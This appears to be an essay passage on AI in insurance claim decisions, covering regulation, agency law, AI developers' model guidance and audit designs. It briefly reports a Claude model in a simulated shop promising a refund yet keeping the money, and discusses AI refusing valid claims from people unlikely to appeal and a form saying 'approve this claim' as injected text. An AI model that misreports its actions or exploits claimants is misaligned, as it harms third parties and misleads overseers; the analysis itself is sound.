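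Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the deploying organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to certain high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, and systems that set prices or assess risk in life and health insurance. The Act does not list the review of health insurance claims. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a system like Robodebt would probably fall outside it, although the GDPR would still apply.

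Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay parts of the Act. The European Commission had proposed December 2, 2027 as the latest starting date for the rules on these high-risk uses. The right to an explanation will have little practical force until those rules take effect.

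Under Article 86, people have to ask for an explanation, whereas Colorado's law requires the organisation to send one without being asked. Colorado's approach is likely to reach more of the people who would otherwise give up.

### What the rules cost

Human review costs money even when the denial is correct. At $50 each, reviewing all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials of 2024 would cost about $205 million, or roughly $6 for each of the 33 million people enrolled. The additional cost would be lower, because insurers already pay for some review. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) expects its law on AI in health care to require no state spending, but that estimate doesn't cover insurers' costs.

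Premiums would rise more because insurers would pay more claims. In the earlier threshold example, an organisation that counted only a tenth of the harm refused 100 claims of $1,000 each, and each claim had a 70% chance of being valid. If a rule made it count all the harm, it would pay all 100 claims. Of the extra $100,000 it spent, $70,000 would go to claims it already owed and $30,000 to invalid ones. Members would pay for both through their premiums, but only the $30,000 is waste.

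Small frauds would also become safer to attempt. If each refusal requires a $50 review, an organisation that considers only its own spending will pay a $40 claim it knows is false. Dishonest claimants can also learn from detailed reasons for a refusal what to write next time. Colorado lets organisations withhold information that would compromise legally required fraud prevention.

SB 1120 and similar laws need not slow approvals, because they let software approve requests without a person. Only the requests that the software cannot approve have to wait for a reviewer. If 1,000 of these arrive each day and each takes 20 minutes, an insurer needs about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. With only 30, the queue grows by 280 requests a day. A strict deadline then encourages the insurer to give whichever answer is quicker. That is refusal if refusing takes a second and approving requires a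 complete file, but approval if refusing requires a thorough review.

Insurers could also respond by covering less. If a plan excludes a treatment altogether, the insurer can refuse it without judging medical need, and most of the state laws on AI review would not apply.

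## What aligning an AI with third-party interests would require

An AI can do what its owner wants and still shift costs onto the people the owner deals with. In the refusal model, software that turns away small valid claims is working as intended, because the refusals save its owner money. Legal penalties can make such refusals unprofitable. Developers could also limit what an AI will do to other people on its owner's behalf, but they would first have to decide how much those people's interests should count.

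### What agency law covers

Agency law governs people who act for someone else, such as a buyer who purchases goods for a company. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer scientists have neglected two central subjects of agency law, the agent's loyalty and the third parties the agent deals with. The usual model in computer science contains only the agent and the person who sets its objective.

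The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act only for the principal's benefit. An agent who is given $10,000 to buy 100 widgets breaches that duty by buying them for $9,000 and keeping the remaining $1,000. An AI shopping agent could cheat its user in a similar way by choosing a $450 item over the same item at $425 because the company running the agent has a deal with the seller charging more.

A third party can hold the principal to an authorised deal if the agent reveals whom it is for, and can sue the agent if the agent hides the principal. An agent who exceeds the principal's instructions may have to compensate a third party who loses money as a result. Without these protections for third parties, a company could send out agents, keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train AI agents to disclose whom they work for.

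Disclosure would not help a policyholder much, because the refusal letter already names the insurer. The duty of loyalty could make things worse. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that passes over the cheapest phonograph because another seller has committed to ending animal cruelty. A human agent who did that would be disloyal, and they conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where loyalty would break the law. An insurer's AI trained this way could refuse any claim it had a lawful excuse to refuse.

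### Four standards for a $70 claim

Suppose a policyholder pays $70 for a blood test and sends the insurer the receipt. The plan covers the test if a doctor ordered it, but the policyholder forgot to attach the order. The insurer's AI finds the order in an earlier claim, which shows that the claim is valid. It also predicts from past cases that someone refused over a missing document will probably not pursue $70. Refusing costs $1, so the insurer would gain $69. The plan's terms are unclear on whether the insurer may reject a claim that arrives without the order.

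A developer or regulator could hold the AI to any of four standards, which generally become more demanding:

- *Legality*: the AI obeys the law.
- *Honesty*: it also does not deceive the other side.
- *Proportion*: it also does not impose costs on others that are out of proportion to its principal's gain.
- *Consideration*: it weighs the other side's interests directly when it decides what to do.

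| Standard | What the AI must do about the $70 claim | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Pay if the plan's terms clearly require it | Refuse if a lawyer could defend the refusal |
| Honesty | Avoid suggesting that the insurer lacks the order | Refuse without mentioning that most appeals succeed |
| Proportion | Use the order on file instead of asking for it again | Refuse outright, if the $69 counts as a legitimate gain |
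| Consideration | Pay if the policyholder's loss, suitably weighted, exceeds the insurer's gain | Refuse if the weight is low |

Legality achieves little here because the terms are unclear and nobody will go to court over $70.

Requiring honesty is more useful. Suppose an insurer has a doctor's order on file from earlier papers and writes, "Your claim did not include a doctor's order." The sentence is true, but most readers would conclude that the insurer does not have the order. An honest letter would have to mention the copy on file, which would make the refusal look absurd. But the insurer could avoid this by having a separate program write the letter without access to the earlier papers.

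A standard of proportion clearly rules out asking the policyholder to send the order again, since that might take an hour of their time and would save the insurer nothing. An outright refusal is harder to rule out, because the insurer gains almost as much ($69) as the policyholder loses ($70). Theft would also be proportionate by that measure, so the standard needs a further rule that keeping money one owes does not count as a gain. The insurer then gains nothing by refusing, and the AI has to pay.

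The same rule also affects consideration. When the AI knows a claim is valid, what it counts as a gain can matter more than how much it cares about the policyholder. Let λ again be the share of the other side's harm that the AI counts. If the AI treats the $69 it saves by refusing as a gain and the policyholder's loss as $70, it pays only if λ is above about 0.99. If refusal would also lead the policyholder to skip a follow-up test, bringing the total harm to $280, a λ of 0.25 is enough. If the AI instead treats the $70 as a debt, it pays even when λ is zero, because refusing costs a dollar and gains nothing.

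Consideration goes further than the other standards when the insurer owes nothing yet. Suppose the earlier papers also show that the policyholder paid for a second covered test and never claimed for it. An AI that weighed the policyholder's interests heavily enough would point this out.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Claude acts on behalf of its principals, but it should give weight to the interests of third parties without taking instructions from them. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but not represent that party's interests.

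This covers honesty and implies a λ above zero, but Anthropic does not specify how far above. Such conduct also would not stop a stronger agent from getting the better price, as the stronger agents did in Anthropic's trading experiment.

Anthropic generally wants Claude to put ethics above helpfulness, so in principle Claude could disobey a business that told it to refuse a valid claim. But Claude's constitution also tells it to follow a business's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. The constitution gives the example of an airline that forbids its chatbot to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its answers as a forecast of delays. Claude should give a business less benefit of the doubt when its instructions could do more harm.

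An insurer might instruct Claude to reject claims without a doctor's order and not to search earlier files. Claude would probably comply, because preventing fraud and protecting privacy are plausible reasons for these rules and losing $70 is a small harm. It would have much stronger grounds to object if told to refuse valid claims from people who are unlikely to appeal. But the two instructions could have similar effects on small claims.

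On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's guidance, which now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". Both values seem to cover a policyholder who gives up on a valid claim. But faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and in a claims department that intent is mainly the insurer's.

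The insurer can also adjust much of the guidance. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the new version moves the rule on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the "user" level, which others can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he also reports an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference.

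The rule on side effects might not have protected the policyholder anyway. The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed examples such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files while doing something else. It also asked models to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users. But if an insurer asks an AI to decide a claim and the AI refuses it, the policyholder's loss is a direct effect of the task.

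OpenAI has firm limits that might apply to large-scale refusals. The 2025 version rules out using OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and Mowshowitz reports that these limits are unchanged. OpenAI probably had graver abuses in mind, and it is unclear whether a policy of refusing small claims would count as such exclusion.

Even an AI that objected would have limited options. In 2025 OpenAI told its models that they may politely push back but should not act as enforcers of law or morality, for instance by reporting their users' misconduct on their own initiative. The AI in the example could therefore tell the insurer that the claim is valid, but it should not pay the claim against instructions or write to a regulator. One good reason for this limit is that an AI that misread a file could otherwise accuse an innocent company.

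Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as intended. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated shop, promised a customer a refund but kept the $3.50.

### User or third party

A policyholder who types a question into an insurer's chatbot is a user under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. In 2025, OpenAI counted the customers of an online shop's service chatbot as users, while acknowledging that their goals may differ from the shop's. Askell and colleagues say that whether Claude should treat someone as a user depends on their role in the conversation. The policyholder is therefore one of the chatbot's principals, but the insurer's instructions normally take precedence.

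Being a user has advantages. Anthropic wants Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing, and gives users some protections that a business cannot override. If the policyholder asks why the insurer refused the claim, an honest chatbot with access to the file should not say that the order is missing. But the policyholder has to know what to ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its chatbot not to mention competitors, and the chatbot steers the customer back to the shop's own products. An insurer could tell its chatbot not to bring up appeals.

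Riedl and Desai see little wrong with a shop's chatbot, because it represents the seller. They object if a platform offers an AI as the customer's own shopping agent and secretly tells it to favour certain sellers. An insurance chatbot that calls itself "your personal claims assistant" is close to the second case, because a policyholder could reasonably believe it works for them.

If the AI only scores files, the policyholder is no longer a user. Askell and colleagues note that businesses sometimes run Claude in automated systems with no human user. The policyholder's words then reach Claude inside a document, and Claude should treat instructions in a document as information, not as commands. OpenAI had a similar rule in 2025. The rule is sensible, since otherwise anyone could write "approve this claim" on a form and expect the AI to obey. But it also means that the AI need not act on a policyholder's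 letter asking the insurer to check last year's papers.

The insurer decides whether policyholders can chat with the AI or whether it only processes their files, so the insurer also largely decides how much protection they get. Many of the systems described earlier work only on files. Some, such as the tool that predicted Millam's nursing-home stay, produce a number and are not general-purpose language models, so neither company's guidance applies to them.

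### Building consideration into the objective

*Be Considerate*, by Alamdari and colleagues, proposes that an AI's reward should depend partly on how well others can pursue their own goals after it has acted. Because those goals are uncertain, the AI averages over a range of possible ones. The designer chooses one weight for the AI's own task and another for everyone else's welfare, and the ratio between them corresponds to λ.

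The difficulty in a claims department is measuring other people's welfare. An AI that learned about harm only from complaints would miss the people who gave up, so in practice the weight it gave to others' welfare (λ) would be lower than the designer chose. To fix this, the insurer would have to find those people and ask what happened to them.

With a penalty for side effects, the designer sets λ less directly, by choosing how heavily to penalise changes to the world. As noted earlier, such a penalty can encourage refusals if it compares each outcome with what would happen if the AI did nothing. The designer could instead compare each outcome with one in which the insurer pays valid claims on time, so that a wrongful refusal counts as a change. But the AI would then have to identify which claims are valid, and an AI that could do this could pay them without the penalty.

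Cooperative AI is the study of how agents with different goals can reach outcomes that are better for both. It does not require changing λ, since each agent can keep its own objective and look for a deal that both prefer. But it has the same limits as Coase's bargain. Such agents would settle the refusal model's $1,000 dispute, while the person with the $70 claim would still have nothing to bargain with.

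Cooperative AI could help more by making an insurer's promises believable, which Chen and colleagues hoped automation would do. For example, an insurer could let an outside auditor verify that its software pays every claim whose proof is already on file.

### Objections

There is good reason to expect an AI that decides claims for an insurer to consider the claimant's interests too. This might be wrong for an agent that is supposed to take sides, such as a lawyer, whose clients don't want a good argument given up because winning would hurt the opponent. But we accept one-sided advocates mainly because the other side can have one too and a judge decides between them. The insurer makes the first decision on a claim, and usually nobody reviews it, so its AI is doing a judge's work for one of the parties.

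By the same reasoning, a patient's appeal tool is an advocate and should be loyal to the patient. It should still be honest and keep the work it creates for others proportionate to what is at stake. The assistant that sent 187 messages to recover £350, including 50 to a politician's office, would have trouble meeting that standard.

A more serious objection is that nobody has agreed on how much weight third-party interests should get. If a developer set λ to 1 in the earlier threshold example, the insurer would pay any claim with at least a 20% chance of being valid. For every 100 claims of $1,000 that each had a 25% chance of being valid, it would pay an average of $75,000 on invalid claims, and other members would bear the cost through their premiums. Those members are also third parties, and they did not ask the developer to decide how generous their insurer should be.

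Leaving the weight λ at zero is also a choice. An AI that treats valid claims as debts can decide the $70 claim without a weight, but weights matter for uncertain claims, where the law sometimes supplies one. In the threshold example, a court that decides on the balance of probabilities in effect applies a λ of 0.25. Legislators can therefore set the weight without mentioning AI, by choosing how sure an insurer must be before it refuses a claim.

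A considerate insurer might also lose customers to a ruthless one. Suppose the ruthless insurer refuses 200,000 small valid claims a year, averaging $50 each, and nobody contests them. If it has a million members, it can charge each of them $10 a year less. Customers choosing a plan see the lower premium but not the refusals. By contrast, OpenAI gave businesses wide latitude in 2025 on the assumption that those that restricted their users too heavily would lose out in the market. That assumption is more plausible for a recipe app that people use every day than for insurance.

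The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether ruthlessness is profitable. The most profitable model in the simulated vending business never lied, while traders in a simulated second-hand market earned much more when told to exploit others. If ruthlessness is profitable, a developer could impose the same minimum standard on every insurer that uses its model. But an insurer could switch to another developer or train its own model, so only a law could bind every insurer.

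An AI may also have too little information about the process to predict the effect of its answer. A model that scores one file has no information about whether a nurse will later phone the patient. An insurer could also divide the work so that one program predicts who will appeal, another sorts claims by that prediction and a third writes the letters. None of the programs would have enough information to detect that the insurer was refusing valid claims from people unlikely to appeal. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new guidance forbids its models to get around restrictions by delegating, but that may not help if the insurer divides the work itself.

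The AI can at least report what it finds. In the $70 case, it could note in the file that the claim is valid and where the order is. If the insurer refused the claim anyway, a court or auditor could find that note. But someone still has to examine the whole process, which a model cannot do from a single file.

### Few ways to challenge an AI agent

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for safeguards of this kind in 63 public documents about AI agents (46 research papers and 17 technical, security and policy sources). They recorded whether a reader could clearly see how each system acts, who can stop it and what happens after a mistake.

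| What a reader could clearly see | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent uses to act | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check before an important action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair a mistake | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and have it reviewed | 1 |

Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an AI's action, and it was a general proposal for designing contestable AI rather than a description of a working agent. Another 28 documents partly described a way to do so, for instance by mentioning feedback without explaining who would review it.

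Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person who gives an agent permission may not be the person who needs a remedy. A booking agent might cancel another passenger's trip, and that passenger may have no access to the agent or its records. They suggest that affected people need to know what the agent did to them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. The policyholder in the $70 case knows which insurer is responsible but doesn't know that the insurer's AI found the order.

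These counts do not show how common such safeguards are in practice. One person coded all the documents, which were chosen for their technical detail. Many of the papers were about other subjects, and companies may have safeguards they do not describe publicly. The study does suggest that developers who recognise effects on third parties often do not explain what those people can do about them.

### A test for deployed systems

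An insurer could pass a review of its AI's instructions and still shift costs onto claimants, so a useful test would measure what happens to claimants. For a few months, the insurer would randomly assign half of its incoming claims to the new AI and half to its existing process. Outside auditors would then compare how claimants fared in the two groups.

Independent reviewers would check a random sample of uncontested refusals from each process, without knowing which process issued them. The auditors would choose the files only after the insurer had made its decisions. If 13% of refusals under the old process were wrong, the auditors would need about 1,800 files from each process for a good chance of detecting a fall to 10%. At an assumed $75 per file, the review would cost about $270,000. The reviewers should also check some approvals, because an AI could eliminate wrongful refusals by paying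 every claim.

The insurer's own accounts would show only the time the AI saved its staff, so auditors would ask a random sample of claimants and doctors' offices, including people who gave up, how long they had spent on each claim. If the AI saved staff ten minutes on each of 100,000 claims, the insurer would save about 16,700 hours. But if 20,000 claimants each spent an extra hour, the two sides together would do about 3,300 more hours of work than before.

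Auditors would report what share of wrongful refusals the insurer had corrected after 30 and 90 days. An average time to correction would be misleading because it leaves out mistakes the insurer never corrects. In the federal audit of denials from 2019, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful ones within three months.

The AI would pass if it did no worse than the old process on any of the three measures. If the old process was poor, a regulator could set fixed limits instead. The uncontested errors also need comparing with errors among all refusals, because if an insurer made appeals harder, its easily corrected mistakes would go uncontested.

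Auditors could test for the conduct in the $70 case by copying a set of valid claims and changing only details that predict whether the claimant will appeal, such as whether earlier letters came from an appeal tool. If the AI refused more claims from people who seemed unlikely to appeal, it would be exploiting claimants who don't appeal, even if nobody had told it to. The auditors would have to run the copies through every program that handles a claim, since an insurer could keep the prediction out of the AI that decides claims and use it in the one that selects files for closer review.
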